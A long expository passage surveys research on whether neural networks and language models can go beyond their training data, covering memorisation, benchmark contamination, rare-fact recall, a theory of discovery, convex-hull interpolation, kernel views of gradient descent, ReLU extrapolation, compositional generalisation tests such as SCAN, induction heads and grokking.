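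Davydov and colleagues gave the models the first 1,000 tokens of each of 1,210 human-written documents, taken from Reddit and scientific papers, and had them continue the text. SmolLM's continuations scored about 1, and SmolLM2's scored slightly higher. Without a prompt, the models produced text that was closer to the training data, especially in short passages. Part of the novelty therefore comes from the prompt, which leads the model to subjects it would rarely reach when generating its most probable text.

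Davydov and colleagues also found reuse of training data over much longer stretches than earlier studies of matching phrases had reported. Their models were small, with at most 1.7 billion weights. Distance from the training data is an imperfect sign of originality, because nonsense has no close match there either. For this reason, they counted only correct answers in their tests on mathematics and factual questions.

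### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data. A high score may then show only that the model has memorized the test. Ruis and colleagues cite work showing that many common benchmarks are heavily contaminated. Developers can search their training text for word sequences that match the test, but these searches miss reworded copies, which can still affect scores.

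Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that closed training data make claims about reasoning untestable for most commercial models. A model's proof is evidence of reasoning if the training data contain nothing like it, and of plagiarism if they contain a near copy. Even if outsiders could search the data, they might miss a copy in another language or formulation. Mossel notes that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text word for word from language models, and he expects models to reproduce ideas in the same way. He wants anyone who credits a model with a discovery to publish the training code, the data, the weights and the full record of prompts and replies.

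Mossel gives no count of supposed discoveries that turned out to be copies, and researchers can still run some tests when the training data are closed. A model that reliably adds random pairs of twenty-digit numbers cannot be remembering the sums, whatever is in its corpus, because there are nearly 10⁴⁰ such pairs. Researchers can also test models on results published after their training cutoff, and Mossel himself suggests comparing old knowledge with new. His objection is strongest for a single impressive proof, because there are no fresh variants to try.

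### Common facts and rare ones

A model with limited space tends to retain what appears often in its training data. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, based largely on how often their subjects appear on the web. Many ask what year an institution was founded. General knowledge may narrow the answer to about 500 possible years, but identifying the right one still takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512), which the model has to store.

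Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. Even the largest model could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

Newer models recalled rare facts no better than older models of the same size, since the small rise in scores that Li measured could be chance. But on general benchmarks, a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. If recall of rare facts had improved in the same way, scores should have risen about ten times as fast as they did. Li's explanation is that better training can fit a skill into fewer weights, but not a list of unrelated facts.

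This comes from a preprint by a single author, Li, at the company Pine AI. Li dropped questions that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right, which makes the rise with model size look smoother than it would for unselected questions. The comparison between older and newer models depends less on this filter.

Frequency in the training data can also affect a model's skills. Ruis and colleagues review several studies critical of language models and say they all found that models reason better about a problem when similar ones were common in their training data. One of these studies, published by McCoy and colleagues in 2023, used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Models did better with a shift of 13, which is much more common online than the others. The rule is equally simple for every shift, so a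 learner that had fully grasped it would do equally well with all of them. Developers have greatly improved such skills since these studies came out between 2022 and 2024, so the studies can't show how large the effect is in current models.

### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The publication year of Stephen King's *The Shining*, 1977, is arbitrary because no rule would let anyone work it out. The fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic because it follows from how decimals work, even if nobody has written it down.

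Arbitrary facts belong to the information question, where people and models are in the same position. Getting a systematic fact right depends on whether the learner has acquired the rule. Many scientific guesses fall in between. For example, known compounds make some new chemical formulas plausible and others absurd, but they don't establish which of the plausible ones exist.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of discovery around this middle ground, starting from facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Suppose a training set has 10,000 documents with one fact each, and 2,000 of the facts occur only once. The chance that a randomly chosen document contains a fact found in no other document is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2. A new document from the same source is compared with 10,000 other documents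 instead of 9,999, so the chance that its fact is missing from the training set is also about 0.2. Statisticians call this chance the missing probability mass.

A calibrated model gives groups of statements about as much probability as they have in the source. Such a model will produce statements it has not seen about a fifth of the time. Kalai and Vempala assumed that unseen false statements vastly outnumber unseen true ones and that nothing in the data favours the true ones. These assumptions are reasonable for publication dates. Under them, nearly all the unseen statements the model produces are false, and no method of learning can make discoveries.

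Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that unseen statements are all equally plausible. They divide statements into those in the training data, a fairly small frontier of plausible candidates, and a huge remainder that the data give no reason to believe. Given the data, each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. If a share γ of what a model draws from the frontier is true, it makes

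γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every false statement. With γ = 1/2 it makes one of each. If one frontier statement in five is true, γ = 1/5 and the ratio is 1/4, so the model makes four false statements per discovery. Statements from outside the frontier add further errors. The same ratio would hold for a person guessing from the same documents, although people can check a guess before announcing it, and so can a model connected to a proof checker.

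The theory also sets a ceiling on the expected probability that a statement from the model is a discovery:

ceiling = β × (r + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

Here r is the rate of facts seen once, c is the calibration error, N is the number of documents and δ is the chance that the bound fails. In the example, r = 0.2 and N = 10,000. If β = 0.5, c = 0 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.035 and the ceiling is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.035), or about 0.12. So with 95% confidence, at most about 12 in every 100 statements should be discoveries.

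This ceiling rises when more facts appear only once in the training set. If every fact appears repeatedly, the documents probably cover most of what their source contains. Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a lower limit, which depends on α and on how many of the model's unseen statements miss the frontier. If α is 0.1 and half of them miss it, the lower limit in this example is about 0.7%, so the theory allows any value from there to almost 12%.

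### Testing the theory

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether models make more discoveries when more of their training facts occur only once. They further trained two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which have cutoffs in June and August 2024. In the materials task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal that didn't name its atoms, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

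The researchers counted a set of elements as seen once if only one training example used it. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, both use the set of hydrogen and oxygen. The researchers built training datasets of 10,000 examples, varying the share of examples with a set seen once from 0 to 100%. They then trained the models on 4,000 more examples with the same share, which included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. The table gives the proportion of test formulas that gpt-oss-20b found in at least one of 16 attempts.

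| Training examples with a set of elements seen once | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal description | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without it | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

In the genomics task, a model received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and had to name the single edit that would change its activity in three kinds of human cell by stated amounts. Training used 20,000 examples and then 4,000 with written reasoning. A sequence counted as seen once if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other. Here too, both models made more discoveries as the share of sequences seen once rose.

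The experiments support a link between facts seen once and discovery, but the effect in the materials task is modest. Raising the share of facts seen once from 0 to 100% increased the success rate by 6.5 points, a relative increase of less than a third, and 5.3 of those points came in the upper half of the range. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that the rate of facts seen once "governs discovery capacity", which is a strong claim for an effect of this size.

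The materials experiment also differs from the theory because it counted sets of elements, whereas the theory is about individual statements that occur once. A training set with a rate of zero could still contain thousands of formulas that each appeared only once. The researchers varied how widely the examples were spread across chemistry. Because 72.3% of the test materials used sets of elements absent from the training data, a model trained on many different sets may simply have been better prepared for the test.

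Uzunoglu and colleagues tried to rule out variety as the explanation. They always used 10,000 examples from 5,000 sets of elements, and raised the share of examples whose set appeared only once from 0 to 40%. The models still made more discoveries, so the total number of sets can't explain the increase. But every set had two examples at 0%, whereas 4,000 sets had one each and the other 1,000 had six each at 40%. The models therefore also got more practice on a smaller group of sets, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this practice from the effect of having more sets seen once.

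The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unused formulas from the 2024 copy, discoveries and false statements increased together, as the theory predicts. The 2025 formulas had a considerably different mix of elements. For these, 98 to 99% of the model's answers were absent from the training data whatever the rate, and training on more facts that appeared only once turned some false answers into discoveries. This result is better than the theory guarantees, and the theory's bounds do not explain it.

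Its prediction about calibration did better. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the reasoning examples once, its calibration error stayed about the same at every rate, and discoveries increased with the rate. With three or five passes, the error grew with the rate and the increase in discoveries disappeared. The researchers also estimated that the share of unseen answers falling outside the frontier stayed steady. But α and β are hard to measure in practice, as they acknowledge, so nobody can yet calculate the ceiling for a real field of science.

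In the materials task, changing the prompt made a bigger difference than changing the share of facts seen once in training. When every training example was seen once, gpt-oss-20b found 27.8% of the formulas from the full prompt and 13.9% when the prompt gave only the elements. Adding half of a chain of reasoning that Claude Opus 5 had written while able to see the answer raised the figure to 56.4%. This result doesn't count as discovery, but it shows that the same weights can find many more formulas with a better input.

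## Predictions between and beyond the training examples

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate, and whether they are right depends a good deal on how they define interpolation. With a single measured quantity, as in the wave-shaped curve that Hasson and colleagues used, it is clear which cases lie between the training examples. But a small photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and it is much less obvious what it means for one photograph to lie between others.

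### The convex hull

The standard definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training examples. If the examples were nails in a board, the hull would be a rubber band stretched around all of them, plus everything inside it. A prediction counts as interpolation if its point lies in the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The definition works in any number of dimensions. For example, a greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels is a point in 100 dimensions, and it lies in the hull if some weighted average of the training pictures reproduces it exactly.

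*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argued that above about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie in the convex hull of the training examples. This is because the volume of a high-dimensional shape is concentrated near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. A disc of radius 0.9 covers 81% of a disc of radius 1, but in 100 dimensions the corresponding share is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Nearly every point is therefore close to the edge in some direction, where it sticks out beyond the others.

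For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues put the number of training examples at which new points start to fall inside the hull at about

N = 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 30 this gives about 1,100 examples. For d = 100, as in the 10-by-10 picture, it gives 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion, and any useful photograph has far more pixels than that picture.

The formula is best read as a lower limit, because the true requirement is higher still. Balestriero and colleagues credit the formula to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, but the pair's 1988 theorem concerns how large a sample can grow before any of its points falls inside the hull of the rest. In a sample of trillions, that can happen long before a particular new point is likely to land inside.

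Tests on real images are consistent with this interpretation. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers. Then, using a random selection of those numbers, they counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000 handwritten digits for training) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
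| CIFAR (50,000 small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (1 million photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 numbers per image, a million photographs were not nearly enough, although the formula would ask for only 1,100. (Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so the formula need not fit them closely.)

Networks still classify these test images well, so if interpolation means staying inside the hull, the claim that networks only interpolate is false. But this does little to answer the critics, who had in mind cases that differ from the training data in some important way. An ordinary test photograph from the same collection doesn't differ in that way.

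### The surface on which natural data lie

The usual reply is that natural data fill very little of the space of possible inputs. Random pixel values, for example, almost always look like static. Photographs of a face change with the angle, the light and the expression, so they lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. On this view, a new case is easy to predict if it is close to a part of the surface that the training examples cover.

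Balestriero and colleagues considered this reply and showed that new points do not fall inside the hull just because the data lie on such a surface. For example, if 360 nails are placed around a circle, one at every degree, the rubber band forms a polygon with 360 sides. A new point on the circle, halfway between two nails, lies just outside the band. In their simulations, the data came from a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the whole curve.

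This is correct, but it shows a flaw in using the hull as a measure and does not refute the reply. The new point on the circle is outside the hull by about 0.004% of the radius, yet the definition treats it the same as a point a mile away. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all its test images fall outside the hull of the training images, and that the extent of the extrapolation is "significant yet limited".

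Whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating also depends on how the data are described. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined activity in the last layer before the output. He trained a second network to compress this activity into as few numbers as possible and then reconstruct it. A few numbers were enough, and better classifiers needed fewer. In this compressed space, most test examples did lie in the hull of the training set. The same network can therefore be extrapolating when the data are described by pixels and interpolating when they are described by the few features it has learned to use. Bonnasse-Gahot, too, concluded that being in the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

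Closeness is a better criterion, but it also depends on which features are compared. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by a few pixels can change nearly every number in it, yet the photograph would still look familiar to any viewer. A useful measure of distance would have to reflect what the network treats as similar.

### Domingos's theorem

Such a measure exists for networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of small, repeated corrections to the weights. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the output of such a network can be written as

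y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here x is the new input, x₁ to xₘ are the training examples, and K measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that works this way, storing examples and comparing each new input with them. Domingos says that a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data", and he describes a deep network's weights as a superposition of its training examples.

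The proof follows the network's output through training. Every step changes the weights by a sum of small pushes, one from each training example, and the push from an example is larger when the network's error on it is larger. A push from example xᵢ also shifts the output for x, by an amount that depends on how far the two outputs rely on the same weights. Adding this overlap up over the whole course of training gives the similarity:

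K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

∇y(x) is a list of how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. The dot means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results. (Influence functions, which researchers use to trace answers back to documents, compare inputs in a similar way.) The last term, b, is the output of the untrained network.

The main objection to Domingos's formula is that its coefficients change with every new input. In an ordinary kernel machine, each aᵢ is fixed after training. In Domingos's formula, aᵢ is an average of the network's errors on example i, weighted toward moments in training when that example resembled x. Domingos concedes this dependence on x in a remark after the proof. Almost any function fits a formula of this shape if its coefficients may vary freely with x, so the restriction on the network's predictions has to come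 from how training produces the coefficients.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also found the varying coefficients hard to interpret. Their cleaner result is that, at each instant, the rate at which the network's output changes is exactly a kernel machine, with a similarity measure that changes as the weights do. They also extended the theorem from infinitely small training steps to steps of ordinary size, with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes.

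Domingos thinks his result helps explain why networks, like many kernel methods, often fail far from their nearest training example. But a weighted comparison with past examples can extrapolate perfectly if its similarity measure suits the task. For example, Domingos's theorem completely covers the model y = wx², which has one weight, w. Suppose w starts at 0 and the model learns from a single example, y = 1 at x = 1. Each change in w changes the output nine times as much at x = 3 as at x = 1, so when training ends at w = 1, the model predicts 9 at x = 3. That prediction is correct for the curve y = x² because the model's designer built in the right shape of curve.

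Domingos notes that inputs can be close in this sense but far apart in the ordinary one, as the peaks of a wave can be. His theorem doesn't specify which inputs a given network will treat as close, so only experiments on that network can determine this. Courtois and colleagues tested networks on increasingly difficult tasks. The networks solved simple tasks with few dimensions perfectly, and the similarity measure helped explain their predictions. On harder tasks, they failed on inputs too different from the training examples. The hardest task was to recover a shape from its outline, which requires determining which regions the outline encloses. These results support Domingos's expectation for that task, but they don't establish a limit for every network.

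### Straight lines beyond the range

Researchers know in more detail how one common kind of network behaves outside the range of its training examples. Many networks are built from units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, a function called ReLU. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a network of such units as a curve fitter that joins many flat pieces into one surface. Small pieces can follow a curve closely where there are examples to fit, but beyond the last example, no training data makes the surface bend again.

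Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained simple ReLU networks on curves and examined their predictions outside the training range. Shortly beyond that range, the predictions followed straight lines in every direction from the origin. Straight lines accounted for over 99% of the variation in the predictions, across networks of different sizes and training settings. The researchers also proved the effect for two-layer networks, assuming infinite width and infinitely small training steps.

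Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from examples between x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 1, the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues in a straight line at that slope, it predicts 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5 at x = 3, but the correct value is 9. At x = 10, it predicts 19 instead of 100. These networks also predicted waves and square roots poorly outside the training range, because they continued in a straight line while the functions curved.

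When the true relationship was a straight line, the networks often extended it correctly, provided their examples covered enough directions. With three inputs, six well-chosen examples are enough in theory, one in each direction along each axis. If one input had stayed constant during training, or some inputs had only ever been positive, errors outside the training range were much larger. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on those photos has no examples in which the animal and the background vary separately.

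How a network extrapolates depends on its units. A two-layer network whose units squared their input extrapolated quadratic curves well, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect of design in networks that work on graphs, such as a map of towns joined by roads. One can find the shortest distance to a town by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring town and the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. If engineers build the step "take the smallest" into the network, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks with suitable built-in steps could predict well on graphs of sizes and structures absent from their training data.

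These are inductive biases. A ReLU network tends to continue in a straight line, which helps it predict some relationships and hurts it with others. A network with a different bias would give a different answer at x = 3 after training on the same examples. The result does not apply directly to language models, which receive numbers as digits in text and can write out a calculation.

### People and curves

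The psychologists Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel gave people a very similar task in *Extrapolation* (1997). Participants saw one quantity on a screen, guessed a second quantity that depended on it, and then saw the correct answer. Depending on the group, the hidden relationship was a straight line, a curve that levelled off, or an arch. Training covered only the middle of the range. The experimenters then tested participants on values above and below that middle section, without giving the answers.

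Participants continued the trend rather than repeating the answer for the nearest value they had learned. They did this fairly accurately for the straight line. For the curves, they usually went in the right direction, but their answers curved too little. DeLosh and colleagues modelled this as a learner who recalls the nearest learned examples and extends a straight line through them. A person who did that after learning y = x² between −1 and 1 would answer about 5 at x = 3, like the ReLU network.

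Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky looked for the bias directly in *Iterated Learning* (2007). They had one person learn a relationship between two quantities, then used that person's test answers as training examples for the next person, in chains of nine people. Some chains started from a rising straight line, others from a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Nearly all ended close to a straight line, usually a rising one, and chains that started from a curve or random pairs often got there within a few people.

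As answers pass down a chain, the original pattern fades and each learner's additions accumulate. If learners combine the examples they see with their own expectations, the answers at the end of the chain reflect those expectations. The chains therefore suggest that people find a rising line the most natural relationship between two quantities. Memory errors could also erase a curve, but they would not by themselves turn random pairs into a line.

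People and simple networks share a weakness on this task. People can avoid it if they recognise the relationship as squaring, which most of them learned at school, because they can then calculate the answer at x = 3. The experiments made this hard by showing quantities one pair at a time without a formula. They measured what people do when they must rely on the examples, which is the fair comparison with a small network trained from scratch on the same curve.

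### The novelty horizon

In *The Novelty Horizon*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) also use the convex hull to argue for a general limit on language models. They place a task beyond a model's novelty horizon if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or depends on information from after the training cutoff. They predict that performance declines gradually inside the horizon and collapses beyond it, and that larger models and better prompts will not help.

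The condition about the cutoff is the information question again, and it applies to people too. The high-dimensional result undermines the hull condition. Kimuya and colleagues allow the hull to be drawn in the space of a model's internal features, which for language models has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nearly every new document would lie outside it. Summarising a new article would then be beyond the horizon, although they list summarising literature among the tasks that models can safely do. They could choose a compressed space in which most ordinary inputs lie inside the hull, as Bonnasse-Gahot did, but then they would have to name the space and calculate where their own test case falls. They never do this, and only assert that the case is outside. They also do not discuss the work of Balestriero and colleagues.

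The researchers' test case was a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. They asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that would generate ten minutes of realistic measurements. One prompt gave the supply's voltage and current and named the sensor, and another added a full description of the experiment. They compared the generated measurements with real ones from an earlier study.

| Averages with a 2.5-volt supply | Voltage across the short | Current |
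|---|---|---|
| Program from the basic prompt | 2.50 V | 50.0 A |
| Program from the full description | 0.05 V | 4.9 A |
| Real measurements | 0.91 V | 8.5 A |

Kimuya and colleagues give most weight to a different finding. For each data set, they subtracted voltage divided by current from the resistance. The difference was about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms for the model's data and about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms for the real data. They call the smaller difference physically impossible and say it proves that the model had not treated voltage and current as separate noisy measurements.

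The calculation cannot prove that. The prompts told the model to compute the resistance, which is done by dividing voltage by current. Subtracting voltage divided by current from that resistance gives zero, apart from rounding, however noisy the two measurements were. Kimuya and colleagues describe the program from the basic prompt as adding independent noise to voltage and current before dividing. The difference in the real data probably reflects rounding or averaging before the resistance was stored. The real data show the same near-perfect agreement for power, which is voltage times current, but in that case Kimuya and colleagues count it as a sign of consistency.

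The model did make mistakes. The basic prompt specified a 20-ampere sensor, yet the program reported 50 amperes. The full description included the diodes, but the model still produced a voltage about 17 times too low. In both cases the noise was also too simple. Successive voltage readings had a correlation of 0.47 in the real data but only 0.05 in the basic program's output.

The cause of these mistakes is less clear. The exact voltage and noise depend on the contacts and the particular sensor, so two laboratories could follow the same description and measure different values. Kimuya and colleagues did not ask engineers to write the same program without seeing the apparatus, so there is no human result to compare. They also tested only one model on one circuit.

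Kimuya and colleagues judged each data set partly by how well it fitted an equation for the circuit, but that equation fitted the real measurements slightly worse than a constant equal to the average voltage would have. The results also did not follow the predicted pattern. The program from the full description stayed entirely in the low-voltage range where ordinary textbook physics applies, which they place inside the horizon. Even there, its current fell as its voltage rose, whereas the current through a resistor rises with voltage.

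A better test would use a model with public training data and vary one feature of the circuit at a time, so that researchers could measure how far each case was from the nearest training examples. They could then see whether errors grow with that distance, and give the same cases to engineers for comparison.

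## Combining known parts in new ways

A case can be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Someone who learns the invented verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice", because "twice" does the same thing to every verb. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability, known as systematic compositionality, and so cannot be good models of the mind. If they were right, people could generalise to new combinations in a way that networks could not, and more training data would help a network only by covering more of the combinations.

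### Copying a digit that was always zero

Marcus made this argument precise in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He described an input as a list of features and defined a network's training space by the feature values that occur in its training examples. A new input lies inside the space if each of its values occurred somewhere in training, even if they never occurred together. For example, if a network is trained on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the space because each position had a 1 in at least one training example. A string with a 1 where every training example had a 0 is outside. Marcus claimed that people routinely extend rules beyond the training space and that the standard networks of the time could not.

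Marcus tested whether a network could learn to copy a binary number. The network had ten input units, ten output units and a hidden layer between them. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, and tested it on odd ones, which end in 1. Given a string of 1s, it returned 1s followed by a final 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus also informally gave adults a five-digit version, and they consistently copied the final 1.

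The last digit fails because of how training adjusts each weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so the third factor was always 0, and the weights leading out of that unit kept their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit was also always 0, so it learned to output 0. The other nine output units learned to copy, but their errors do not appear in the equation for the tenth. Copying each digit was therefore a separate task for this network, and what the nine units learned could not carry over to the tenth.

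Marcus accepts that 0 is a reasonable guess, since the last digit had always been 0, but he notes that people guess differently. Further training on a related task did not help. A network that he taught to copy all ten digits, and then to reverse strings of even numbers, still failed to reverse strings of odd numbers. People who see "W X H" become "H X W" and "H K X" become "X K H" readily turn "S O C" into "C O S". Marcus concluded that the mind has built-in machinery for variables, which are placeholders that any item can fill, like the x in "copy x".

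Defenders of network models agreed that a network can generalise to a new case only if that case overlaps with old ones. But they replied that the overlap can be in the network's internal representations, which change with training, and need not be in the input. Suppose a baby has heard "de-li-li" and "wi-di-di" and now hears "ba-po-po". The new syllables may share no useful features with the old ones. But if the baby's hearing also registers whether each syllable repeats the one before, all three sequences end in "different, same", and ordinary statistical learning about that pattern covers the new sequence.

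This reply needs an explanation of where the code for "same" comes from. Marcus had already objected that if a modeller picks the code by hand to avoid the problem, the success comes from the modeller's choice. He also considered a device that moves along the string and applies one weight to each digit in turn. It would copy odd numbers correctly, but he argued that it implements the rule "copy each digit" and so supports his own view. The transformer, the design behind current language models, also uses the same weights at every position, so his proof about the networks of 1998 does not directly apply to it.

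### Learning to jump

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a larger test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the sequence is turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. The table gives the best average score on commands absent from training.

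| Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The last two rows differ because the left turn appeared in many training sequences, including those for commands like "walk left". The jump action appeared only as the answer to the one-word command "jump". A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not have needed more examples with "jump", but the networks' score rose to 38.3% when Lake and Baroni added 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training data, and to 88.4% when they added 32.

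The pattern of successes and failures was odd even for "turn left", where the score was 90%. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake it is hard to imagine a person making if they understood the longer command.

Lake and Baroni concede that a network that has seen "jump" only on its own has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which makes SCAN a severe test in that respect. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would find the task easy.

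### People and a network take the same test

Six years later, Lake and Baroni made the comparison in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Twenty-five people learned an invented language whose phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" is a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, followed by green, red, green.

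The participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then produced the circles for 10 new phrases. The network was a small transformer with 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated language, a set of examples and some new phrases to interpret. Because "dax" could mean something different in the next episode, the network could reduce its errors only by using the examples in its input. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the participants' language, which had not appeared in the training episodes.

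| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right when the answer was longer than any in the 14 examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is partly by design. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, so in training they replaced some correct answers with the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the rates people make them. The percentages also come from sampling among the network's possible answers. When the best of ten trained networks always gave its most probable answer, it got every phrase right, which is better evidence that a standard network can combine known parts reliably.

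The same approach nearly solved the "jump" test in SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on episodes that each reassigned the meanings of words, and it got 0.22% of the combinations with "jump" wrong. The same kind of transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% wrong. In *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) attribute the difference to ordinary training giving a network no incentive or practice to combine parts in new ways.

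If this explanation is right, the answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on which training set is meant. The test phrases were out-of-distribution relative to the 14 examples, but the language as a whole resembled the 100,000 languages used in training. Lake and Baroni do not expect this kind of practice to help with an episode unlike those the network practised on. Their human participants had practised too, by learning new words and using them in sentences all their lives. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the training procedure is not a realistic account of childhood, but children do get better at learning words as they grow.

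### Two rules inside networks

Scores alone cannot show whether a network follows a rule or reaches the right answers some other way. For a few simple rules, researchers have traced the calculation inside networks.

One of Marcus's tests suits the first example. He trained a recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When he gave it "a blicket is a", with a word it had not met, it did not answer "blicket". A transformer can complete this sentence with a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how such a pair works:

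1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word into the position after it. The position of "blicket" now carries the information that "a" came just before.
2. At the final "a", a head in a later layer gives most weight to positions that carry this mark, and so picks out "blicket".
3. The later head copies "blicket" to the output and makes it more probable as the next word.

The later head is called an induction head. The three steps don't depend on what "blicket" means or on how often it follows "a" in the training data. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking whether the heads help it predict the second copy. The heads follow the rule that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. This rule has a placeholder for any token, much like Marcus's variables.

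The output still has to be something the network can produce. If a token never occurred in training, its output unit has the same problem as Marcus's tenth digit, and Lake and Baroni's network could not produce new symbols either. Language models largely avoid this problem because their software splits an unfamiliar word into shorter tokens that did occur in training.

Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models that had only attention layers, and found that most learning from the prompt depended on them. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. The heads form early in training, just when models begin to predict tokens late in a text much better than early ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found that large models also have heads that copy whole words along with their meanings, rather than single tokens.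 When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

The second example is addition on a circle, as on a clock face, where 7 + 8 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a circle of 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a late jump in generalisation that researchers call grokking.

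The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (210°) | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 8 (240°) | −0.5 | −0.87 |

It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

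sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

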